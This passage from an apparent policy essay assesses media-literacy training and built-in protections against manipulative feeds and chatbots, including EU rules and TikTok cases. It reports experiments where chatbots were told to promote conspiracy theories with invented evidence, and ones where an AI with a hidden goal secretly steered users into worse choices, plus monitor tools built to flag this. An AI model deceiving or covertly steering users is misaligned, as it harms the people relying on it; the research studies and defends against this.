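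## Why training individuals has limits

A warning helps only people who think it applies to them, and most people believe that manipulation works mainly on others. Psychologists call this belief the illusion of invulnerability. It is one of several reasons to doubt that even improved training could protect the public by itself.

### People who think nobody can fool them

Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught people to tell genuine experts in advertisements from impostors, such as a model posing as a stockbroker. In the last of their three experiments, they told one group that anyone can fall for such advertisements. Another group first rated an advertisement, and the researchers then pointed out that anyone who had found it even slightly convincing had fallen for a fake. Resistance improved only among the people who had seen their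 own mistake. In the first experiment, the lesson also made advertisements with genuine experts more persuasive, so it did more than spread suspicion.

Outside a course, people seldom get proof that they can be fooled. Most users of the biased writing assistants thought the suggestions were balanced, and nobody tells users of an ordinary feed which posts misled them. Teachers can provide this proof by letting chatbots fool students in harmless tasks, as Komissarov proposes. That could remove much of the problem for those students, although someone who fell for a fake stockbroker in class may still feel safe from tricks the class didn't cover.

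### Persuaders that change tactics

Lessons prepare people for tactics that are already known. The review *Countering Misinformation* notes that inoculation usually has to be fairly specific to work, and that it isn't always possible to predict what people will see.

Even a broad lesson protects unevenly. McPhedran and colleagues warned people about misinformation in general and taught them which features of a post help reveal it. On their simulated platform, this cut the odds of liking or loving a misleading post by 59%. But for all reactions combined, the lesson's effect on individual posts differed significantly from its average for eight of the ten posts about politics and finance, and for two of the five about health. Software that ranks posts by predicted reactions would start to show more of the posts that the lesson affected least.

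Suppose a persuader's best tactic moves people by 5 points and the second-best by 4.5. If a course halves the effect of the best tactic, a trial of that tactic alone would show a 50% reduction. But the persuader can switch to the second tactic and still move people by 4.5 points, so the real reduction is 10%.

This is less of a problem if a lesson also protects against techniques it did not teach, as some of the inoculation videos did. The substitute may also be an improvement. If people stop responding to fake experts and campaigners have to use real evidence instead, the lesson has succeeded, even if they persuade as many people as before.

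A system can also mislead people using only true items. Of 100 accurate reports about a vaccine, for example, 95 might describe routine use and five might describe serious side effects. If the five draw the most replies, a feed that ranks by replies will put them at the top. Readers may conclude that serious side effects are common, though they have seen no false statements or fallacies. A perfect score on a discernment test would not help them, because people judge one item at a time in such tests.

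Some courses teach lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other websites say about its source. According to *Countering Misinformation*, a growing body of research finds that these courses make people do this more often. Lateral reading would expose a fake expert, but for the vaccine reports it would only confirm that each one came from a reputable newspaper. The reader would need to ask how many people had received the vaccine without any trouble, and few people are likely to ask that kind of question about every subject in their feed.

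### What vigilance costs

Someone who scrolls past 300 posts in a day would need two and a half hours to spend 30 seconds checking each one. In practice, people can check only a few posts, and they have to choose them before they know which ones are misleading.

Some vigilance may take less effort than this. *Comparing the impact of explicit and implicit resistance induction strategies*, a 2014 study, tested explicit warnings against simple reminders of a time someone had tried to influence the participant. The reminders helped people resist just as well and took less mental effort.

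Getting people to learn is a harder problem. *Interventions to Combat Misinformation* points out that people who do not want to learn will not, so voluntary lessons do little for them. Because schools can require attendance, media literacy teaching has concentrated on the young, and researchers have paid less attention to what would work for older adults. People may also ignore a lesson if they distrust whoever provides it.

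Training seems to help careless thinkers as well as careful ones. McPhedran and colleagues gave participants puzzles that have a tempting but wrong answer, and found that the lesson worked about equally well whatever their scores. However, they paid everyone to take part, so the result does not show whether careless thinkers would choose to take a lesson.

### Reach and decay multiply

The limits on reach and durability compound each other. A simple illustration multiplies three quantities:

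fall in total persuasion = share of people trained × reduction among them × share of that reduction that lasts

If training reaches 30% of people, initially halves persuasion among them and keeps half that effect, total persuasion falls by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%. A campaign that would have moved the population by 10 points on average still moves it by 9.25. All three inputs are assumptions, so other values are worth testing.

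| People trained | Reduction at first | Share of the reduction that lasts | Fall in total persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 1.25% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| 30% | 50% | 100% | 15% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% |

The last row might describe a good school course that nearly everyone takes and mostly remembers. Such a course would help substantially, but nearly two-thirds of the persuasion would remain.

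The third input depends heavily on repetition. Suppose the protection halves every month, which is plausible given the measured decay. With one lesson a year, people have on average about 12% of the original protection, and total persuasion falls by 1.8%. If a monthly reminder fully restores the protection, the average is 72% and total persuasion falls by 10.8%.

The formula also assumes that trained people are as exposed and as easily swayed as everyone else. If the 30% who sign up are cautious people who account for only 15% of all persuasion, total persuasion falls by 3.75% instead of 7.5%. If a school or charity manages to train the 30% who account for 60% of it, the total falls by 15%. Choosing the right people can therefore matter as much as doubling the number trained.

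Experience with other ways of changing behaviour suggests caution about the second input too. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) cites an analysis of all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that use behavioural science to improve public services. The trials covered 23 million people and had an average effect of 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70% of the difference. Although lessons differ from nudges, researchers who study them also have more reason to publish successes than failures.

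### Whether individual remedies crowd out systemic ones

Chater and Loewenstein argue that training individuals can do harm, so a small benefit may not be worth having even if the training costs little. They distinguish the *i-frame*, which treats a social problem as a matter of individual weakness, from the *s-frame*, which looks at the rules and institutions people live under. Both behavioural scientists spent much of their careers on individual remedies, which they now think was a mistake.

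Chater and Loewenstein give obesity as an example. Obesity has risen over time and differs between countries, but there is no evidence that variation in people's preference for immediate pleasure over future health explains either pattern, although researchers often blame that preference. Migrants often come to resemble their new neighbours in weight, which suggests that the food system plays a role. Chater and Loewenstein say that the food industry has nevertheless promoted personal responsibility while lobbying against regulation. They describe a similar pattern in climate policy, where the oil company BP popularised the personal "carbon footprint" with an online calculator that nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004.

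Social media companies have also offered training. Facebook has a digital literacy library, and Twitter worked with UNESCO on media literacy. *Countering Misinformation* criticizes platforms for generally releasing no information about how many people use such measures. This resembles the pattern that Chater and Loewenstein describe, but companies may offer training because they think it helps.

The most important question is whether individual remedies reduce support for systemic ones, an effect known as *crowding out*. Some experiments have found that they do. In one that Chater and Loewenstein describe, people who learned about a possible nudge towards green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax. In another, Japanese households that had to list their own energy-saving actions also supported such a tax less.

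*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants learned about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others about taxes and mandates. The first group held individuals more responsible for solving the problem than the second did, and was more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals rather than one that seeks systemic reform. Both groups had learned about policies, so part of the difference may have arisen because reading about taxes and mandates increased support for systemic reform.

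Other studies have found no crowding out. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) showed more than 1,200 people in Iran and Australia different mixtures of individual and systemic climate policies. Support for systemic policies was the same whichever mixture people saw. The researchers suggest that *Costly Distractions* found an effect because its participants also had to propose policies, and may have repeated the kind they had just read about.

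The results may conflict less than they seem to. Ghasemi and colleagues had about 100 people per group in their first experiment and about 200 in their second, so they could easily have missed a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. A meta-analysis cited by Chater and Loewenstein found that environmentally friendly behaviour slightly reduced support for policies. Crowding out therefore seems to happen in some circumstances, usually with a small effect.

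It may also be avoidable. When researchers told people how little the green energy nudge would achieve, support for the carbon tax rose. Raimi (2022) therefore recommends that campaigns accurately describe how effective individual actions are. For media literacy, that would mean telling the public that a course helps somewhat and that its effect wears off, instead of promising immunity.

Sunstein (2023), who helped develop the idea of nudging, goes further and says there is no empirical support for the claim that helping individuals makes systemic reform less likely. His view is hard to reconcile with the experiments unless he means only reforms that governments carry out. If so, he has a point, because the experiments mostly measured opinions and small donations. In *i-Frame interventions enhance s-frame interventions*, Zhao and Chen (2023) argue that individual measures can even increase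 support for systemic reform.

None of these experiments was about feeds or chatbots, so we don't know whether a media literacy campaign weakens support for regulating platforms. Climate policy may be a poor guide, because a carbon tax costs voters money and so gives them a reason to welcome a cheaper alternative, whereas most users would pay nothing directly for a change in how a feed ranks posts. King, Phillips and Carley asked 1,010 American social media users about ten measures governments and platforms could take against misinformation. Support depended most on whether a measure seemed fair, and less on whether it seemed effective. A course that makes regulation look less necessary might therefore not reduce support for it much.

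Chater and Loewenstein also argue that reliance on randomised trials favours individual remedies, since researchers can easily send different letters to different people but can rarely give them different laws. This argument applies less to feeds, because a platform can change its ranking for a random half of its users. But such experiments miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes, so relying on them may also lead researchers to undervalue systemic measures.

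### Whether teaching doubt feeds distrust

The technology researcher danah boyd, founder of the research institute Data & Society, raised a different objection. In *You Think You Want Media Literacy… Do You?*, boyd (2018) describes media literacy as a form of critical thinking that "asks people to doubt what they see". She worries that if a lesson teaches people to question what they believed but gives them no better way to make sense of the world, others may supply their own.

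Her clearest example is an advertising campaign by the Russian broadcaster RT with the slogan "question more". In one advertisement, RT asked how reliable the evidence was that human activity affects the climate, and said that people could make a balanced judgement only if they were better informed. The advertisement sounded much like a lesson in critical thinking. Most Americans already distrusted the news media, boyd adds, so a pupil who learns to look for bias in the news may conclude that journalists are lying. She also thinks that many people who post falsehoods know they are false, or don't care, and post them to show which side they are on, which a lesson in spotting falsehoods would not change.

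Her argument rests on examples, which cannot show how often lessons have this effect, but it has some experimental support. EastMojo's *Can prebunking outpace fake news?* (2025) reports a study in which prebunking improved the detection of fake news overall but sometimes made people prone to conspiracy theories more sceptical of true news. *Countering Misinformation* replies that boyd fails to distinguish healthy scepticism from cynicism. The distinction is sound, but a teacher cannot guarantee that a pupil will learn healthy scepticism rather than cynicism.

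The outcome probably depends on how trusting people are before the training. The pupils in Bihar believed almost everything at first, and the slight extra doubt they developed about true claims had disappeared after four months. The same lesson could do more harm in a class that already trusts nothing. This would explain why a course can work well in one country and disappoint in another, though nobody seems to have compared the effects of the same course on trusting and distrustful groups.

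boyd does not want schools to stop teaching the subject. She proposes lessons about pupils' own minds, covering confirmation bias, the way people fill gaps in what they know, and the reasons why two people can read the same article differently. She calls these lessons "antibodies" but admits that knowing about manipulation does not always enable a person to resist it. A course of this kind would at least direct some of the doubt at the pupil's own first reaction instead of at the news.

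### Skills that people take with them

Supporters of training have a good argument that does not depend on large effects. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff use the term *boosting* for measures that aim "to improve people's competence to make their own choices", in a definition quoted by *Countering Misinformation*. A nudge usually stops working when someone removes it, but a boost changes what the person can do, so it should work on any platform, including one that regulators can't reach or whose owner has abandoned its safeguards.

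People are also free to ignore boosting, so it poses little threat to free expression, whereas some authoritarian governments have used laws against false information to punish their critics. When a government is itself trying to manipulate its citizens, they cannot rely on it for protection, but they can still use what they have learned.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the competence lasts. A 19-second video hardly counts as a boost if its lesson fades in weeks. The school course in Bihar fits the definition better, since pupils could still apply what they learned to unfamiliar political claims months later. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's idea therefore supports long courses and repeated practice more than the brief lessons that are easiest to give to millions of people.

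### Partial resistance in a network

The reach-and-decay calculation treats each person separately. But people pass claims on, so someone who resists a rumour may protect others who were never trained. Researchers often study this with models of infectious disease, as *IPSR Model* (2025) describes.

In the simplest such model, each person who spreads a rumour initially passes it to R others on average. The share of the population that the rumour eventually reaches is the solution of

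share = 1 − e^(−R × share)

where e is about 2.718. If R is 1.2, the rumour reaches about 31% of people. Suppose training lowers R by 7.5%, to 1.11. The rumour then reaches only 19%, so a small amount of resistance has cut its audience by nearly two-fifths. If R starts at 3, the same training reduces the audience only from 94% to 92%. Partial resistance works best against rumours that are barely spreading, because a rumour dies out once R falls below 1.

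This assumes that people who resist a claim also stop sharing it, but trials outside the laboratory have found little evidence that they do. It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which is not true on social media.

*Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) describes a more realistic simulation. Its citizens receive messages from each other and from broadcasters, some honest and some biased. They reject a message if they distrust its source or notice signs of manipulation, and otherwise update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They also drop contacts whose posts contradict what they now believe. Training makes citizens more likely to notice signs of manipulation, but the benefit starts to fade after two rounds and is gone after six, while the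 simulation runs for up to 25.

As beliefs spread, citizens sorted themselves into groups that reinforced whatever their members already thought, true or false. Training had to reach enough people before these groups formed. If it did, it could also protect untrained people, much as vaccination protects the unvaccinated, and it did not necessarily lead citizens to reject more true messages.

These results depend on some favourable assumptions. Pilditch and colleagues took a typical laboratory effect of training, 0.3 standard deviations, and raised citizens' sensitivity to manipulation by 0.3 on the model's own scale, although the two may not be equivalent. In the model, a broadcaster's message also carries more signs of manipulation the further it departs from what the audience expects. A falsehood that most people already believe, or a misleading selection of true reports, would therefore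 carry few signs. The simulation of Italian social media by Pisani and colleagues, fitted to real data, gave less reason to expect much from prebunking.

Network effects can help only where messages spread from person to person. If a feed shows a post directly to millions of users, one person's refusal to share it protects few others. When a chatbot talks to each user in private, one user's resistance does not protect the others.

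## Protection built into systems and rules

A change to a chatbot or feed reaches everyone who uses it, whereas a lesson protects only the people who take it. The simplest change is to add a line to a chatbot's standing instructions. Costello and colleagues tested such a line in experiments where chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about.

### An instruction to stay accurate

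When the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to argue for the theory, it did so in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100. OpenAI's safeguards seem to have made little difference, since a version without them raised belief by 13.6 points. In another experiment, with 818 people, the researchers also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and it raised belief by just 4.6 points. When it argued against a theory, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 without the instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction therefore removed most of the harmful effect while weakening honest persuasion little or not at all, although the researchers recruited the groups separately.

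The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory. It often began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory but with only 64% of its usual effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the refusals, but by a rough calculation from their figures, the weaker arguments account for about four points of the seven-point reduction and the refusals for about three.

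Accuracy did not remove the whole effect, because true statements can mislead. With the instruction, 5.9% of the chatbot's claims supporting a theory were clearly false, down from 22.8%. The chatbot could still stress suggestive facts, leave out context or pair two true claims to imply a false conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 11 points without the instruction and 5 points with it.

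In the last experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four models that were then among the most advanced. The researchers allowed all four to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told the models to promote a theory.

| Model | Followed the instruction | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
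| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, so a company can evidently build this kind of resistance into a capable model. The other three companies had not done so. Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini, though the share of its claims that were false was about half of theirs, which is another sign that persuasion does not depend on lying. All four companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

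Refusing to argue for a theory also has a drawback when the theory is true. An automated check classed 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that always argued against them would seldom have been wrong. But on questions that divide experts, a company that chooses what its model will not argue for also controls which views users can hear the model defend.

People were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the chatbot argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after the chatbot argued for it. A misleading chatbot may therefore spread its message less far beyond its own users than an honest one, though no participant actually posted anything.

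### Tools that sit beside the user

Instructions protect people only if whoever controls the chatbot wants to protect them. A second program, called a warden in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), can watch the conversation on the user's behalf. After each of the chatbot's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a private note about possible manipulation. It cannot block anything, and it sees only the conversation, not the chatbot's hidden reasoning.

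Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant access, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant into a worse fund with a high broker's fee. Participants made the choice that served the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some would have made that choice anyway, so neither figure measures the AI's influence alone.

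The warden also reduced honest advisers' success rate by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task it wrongly treated ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering, and in the investment task it treated honest advice about expected returns as suspect. Some of the harm was mild, since people who refused to give the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it particular files instead.

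Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how many advisers are dishonest. In the experiment, half were. If only 5 in 100 were dishonest, the warden would prevent about two bad decisions in every 100 and spoil about eight good ones. At these rates, it prevents more mistakes than it causes only if at least one in five advisers is dishonest. The balance improves if people use a warden only for high-stakes decisions, or with advisers that have something to sell.

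Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which language models played the users. A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut the dishonest AI's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as capable as the dishonest AI cut it to 10.8%. If this held for people, a modest program on someone's own computer could guard them against a much stronger chatbot. But no single simulated user predicted real people's decisions well.

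Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed tool. In their study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday subject such as managing money, and it secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful belief. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic. These users could open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counted the tactics across the conversation.

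People without the interface moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those with the interface did not resist mainly by confronting the chatbot. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% questioned its motives. Those who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further, but this may be because people who are hard to persuade are more inclined to push back.

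This result depended on help that no real manipulator would give. The chatbot had instructions to plan its tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed the plan. The researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone and gave up. When two of them labelled the same 100 replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The warden also had only the text, but it had the easier task of judging whether something was wrong, without naming the tactic.

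The study included no honest chatbot, so it cannot show how often people would reject good advice because of a mistaken tag. It also cannot separate the effect of the tags from that of the opening notice. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a warning of a few sentences removed about half of a chatbot's effect, so the notice may account for much of the result here. Smith and colleagues are also concerned that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which might reassure people that they can safely go on talking to a chatbot they ought to leave.

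A button that checks an answer is a simpler aid. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Each of the 477 participants asked a supposed health assistant one question and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the answer more credible when the chatbot was conversational. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could press a button to check the answer, some had to press one before going on, and some had no aid.

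Trust fell only among people who pressed a button to check the answer, not among those who only saw the icon. Nearly half of participants checked when it was optional, but they may have been more doubtful to begin with. Making the button compulsory avoids that problem, but users would probably tire of it. Because every answer was false, the experiment does not show whether checking a true answer makes people trust it more.

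### How an outside audit could find a slant

These tools work on one conversation at a time, and a user who sees only one conversation can rarely tell whether a slanted answer came from a slanted chatbot or from chance. An auditor can ask the same question hundreds of times, each in a new conversation, and have people or software score the answers with the chatbot's name hidden. The auditor then compares the scores with those of other chatbots, with the same chatbot's scores from a month earlier, or with its scores on a mirror-image question about the other party or policy.

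The smaller a chatbot's slant, the more answers an auditor needs to detect it. If a balanced chatbot would favour each side of an issue half the time, an auditor would need about 200 answers to reliably detect one that favoured a side 60% of the time, and about 5,000 to detect one that did so 52% of the time. Software can easily send that many questions. Unprompted remarks are just as easy to find. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the slanted chatbot brought up basic income in 11% of the conversations that gave it an opening. An auditor who sent it 300 such openings would expect about 33 mentions, compared with about three from an ordinary chatbot that raised the subject 1% of the time.

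A slant that depends on the user is harder to detect. The chatbot in that experiment argued against each participant's view, so an auditor who averaged its answers over many users might have found arguments on both sides and judged the chatbot balanced. To detect the pattern, the auditor would need test accounts that state different opinions and have enough past conversations to pass for real users. A company that could recognise those accounts could give them unslanted answers.

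Audits also need a standard of balance. Comparing several chatbots shows which one differs from the rest, but not which one is right, and it can't detect a bias they all share. The method works best for detecting change. If a chatbot's answers about a candidate shift overnight while its competitors' answers stay the same, the company should explain why.

### What European law forbids

The European Union has gone further than most governments in writing such protections into law. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. A system falls under the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

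- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

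A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, with similar conditions about distortion and harm. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Tufekci's hypothetical seller of Las Vegas tickets to people entering a manic phase would probably fall under the second ban, which also covers harmful effects that nobody intended. The first ban is less clear about unintended manipulation. The distortion of behaviour need not be intended, but a technique that is not subliminal must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. Lawyers could dispute whether that word fits a technique that software found by itself.

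The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what the experiments measured. If a company secretly shifted its users' opinion of basic income by a fraction of a point, most people would resent it, but it would be hard to show significant harm to anyone. A campaign chatbot that openly argues for a candidate probably fails the first condition too. It is also difficult to prove that a system changed somebody's decision, because that requires a comparison with similar people who did not use the system, and usually only the company can make that comparison.

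The Act separately requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. This may be desirable for other reasons, but in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment the chatbot became less persuasive only when people saw its instructions, which the Act does not require companies to disclose.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It requires no proof of significant harm. It does not cover practices that already fall under EU consumer or data protection law, a gap that EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as deliberate.

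Other articles require platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which main factors determine what users see, and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone is like or will do. People can avoid profiling this way, but only if they find the option and use it. Even then, the effect may be limited. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, switching established users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

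The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create, pay for a yearly independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data. These duties have led to the most direct challenge yet to ranking by engagement.

### Cases against addictive design

In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to features such as infinite scrolling, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the finding "categorically false" and promised to challenge it.

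On 6 November the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against the way TikTok ranks videos. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok's feed recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes this as potentially harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials told journalists this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that one official said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

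The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, and make the controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

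In the weighted sum that most feeds use, this would mean removing one term and giving another more weight. Milli and colleagues' results from re-sorting tweets suggest that the feed would become calmer but more one-sided. That may well be worthwhile for mental health, which is the Commission's concern.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that lasting reform needs binding rules on design, not quick fixes. On 11 November, the European Commission proposed such rules in the Digital Fairness Act (European Commission, *Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). The act would prohibit every business with an online interface, not just platforms, from using the interface's design to manipulate consumers. It would also ban ten specific tricks outright, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.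 The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

The proposal takes a gentler approach to addictive features. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, users would be able to turn off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. The foresight test matters for systems that nobody meant to be manipulative, because a company could not excuse itself by saying that the software had produced the trick. The features include autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI, so the rule might cover a companion app that sends a complaint when its user says goodbye.

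The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that an off switch leaves the work to users, and fears a repeat of the cookie notices that people now click away without reading. Domínguez de Olazábal works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, but the objection is consistent with research on defaults and on warnings that people see too often.

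The proposal also lacks a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which was part of the Commission's preferred option and would have suited Tufekci's example. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the published text bans such advertising only when it targets people known to be minors or uses sensitive categories of personal data, such as health data. A seller that merely noticed when people were lonely or tired could probably still target them.

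In the United States, pressure has come through the courts. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026 (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*) is trivial for companies of this size, but many similar judgements would not be. The case concerned compulsive use and its harm to one person, so it provides little evidence about whether feeds change people's opinions.

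### Objections to rules against manipulation

A rule against manipulation requires someone to decide what counts, and philosophers do not agree on a definition. Even with a list of 17 tactics, Smith and colleagues agreed only moderately about which ones a chatbot was using. A regulator judging individual conversations would face the same difficulty, with large fines at stake.

A list of banned designs avoids much of this problem, because a company can check in advance whether it sends fake notifications. But a list covers only known tricks, and software that optimises for engagement may find others. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add to the list without a new law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this power and argues that it should cover offline tricks too. This power would also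 give one institution considerable freedom to decide what counts as manipulation.

Limits on persuasion can also conflict with free expression. A rule that made chatbots less persuasive in general would weaken honest campaigners too, and users have an interest in hearing good arguments. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in its feeds as expression protected by the Constitution. The majority did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no standards set by the platform. Rules about how software may use data on viewing time may therefore be easier to defend than rules about what it may show. They also give a government less opportunity to suppress views it dislikes.

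Some people find such rules paternalistic, because adults may enjoy endless scrolling and should be free to choose it. This is a good argument against banning a feature, but a weaker one against turning it off by default, since anyone who wants it can turn it back on. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted such features to be off until the user chose them. These respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure does not represent the public. The experiment on digital addiction, in which most participants set binding limits on their own use, is better evidence that many people want help resisting such designs.

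The most serious weakness of built-in protection is that the company that runs the system usually controls it. A company can delete an instruction to be accurate as easily as it added it, and Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election were temporary. The DSA relies partly on platforms to assess their own risks. According to Martin, TikTok had identified some of the problems when assessing its risks, but the Commission found that TikTok had neither analysed them properly nor introduced adequate safeguards.

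Protections that the company does not control reduce this dependence. A user could run a warden made by someone else, though it would have to read their private conversations and might have its own biases. Outside auditors can detect changes that a company does not announce, and regulators can punish the company for them, but regulators are slow. A company can change its feed's ranking in an afternoon, while the Commission's November findings on TikTok came more than two years after it opened its investigation and are still preliminary.
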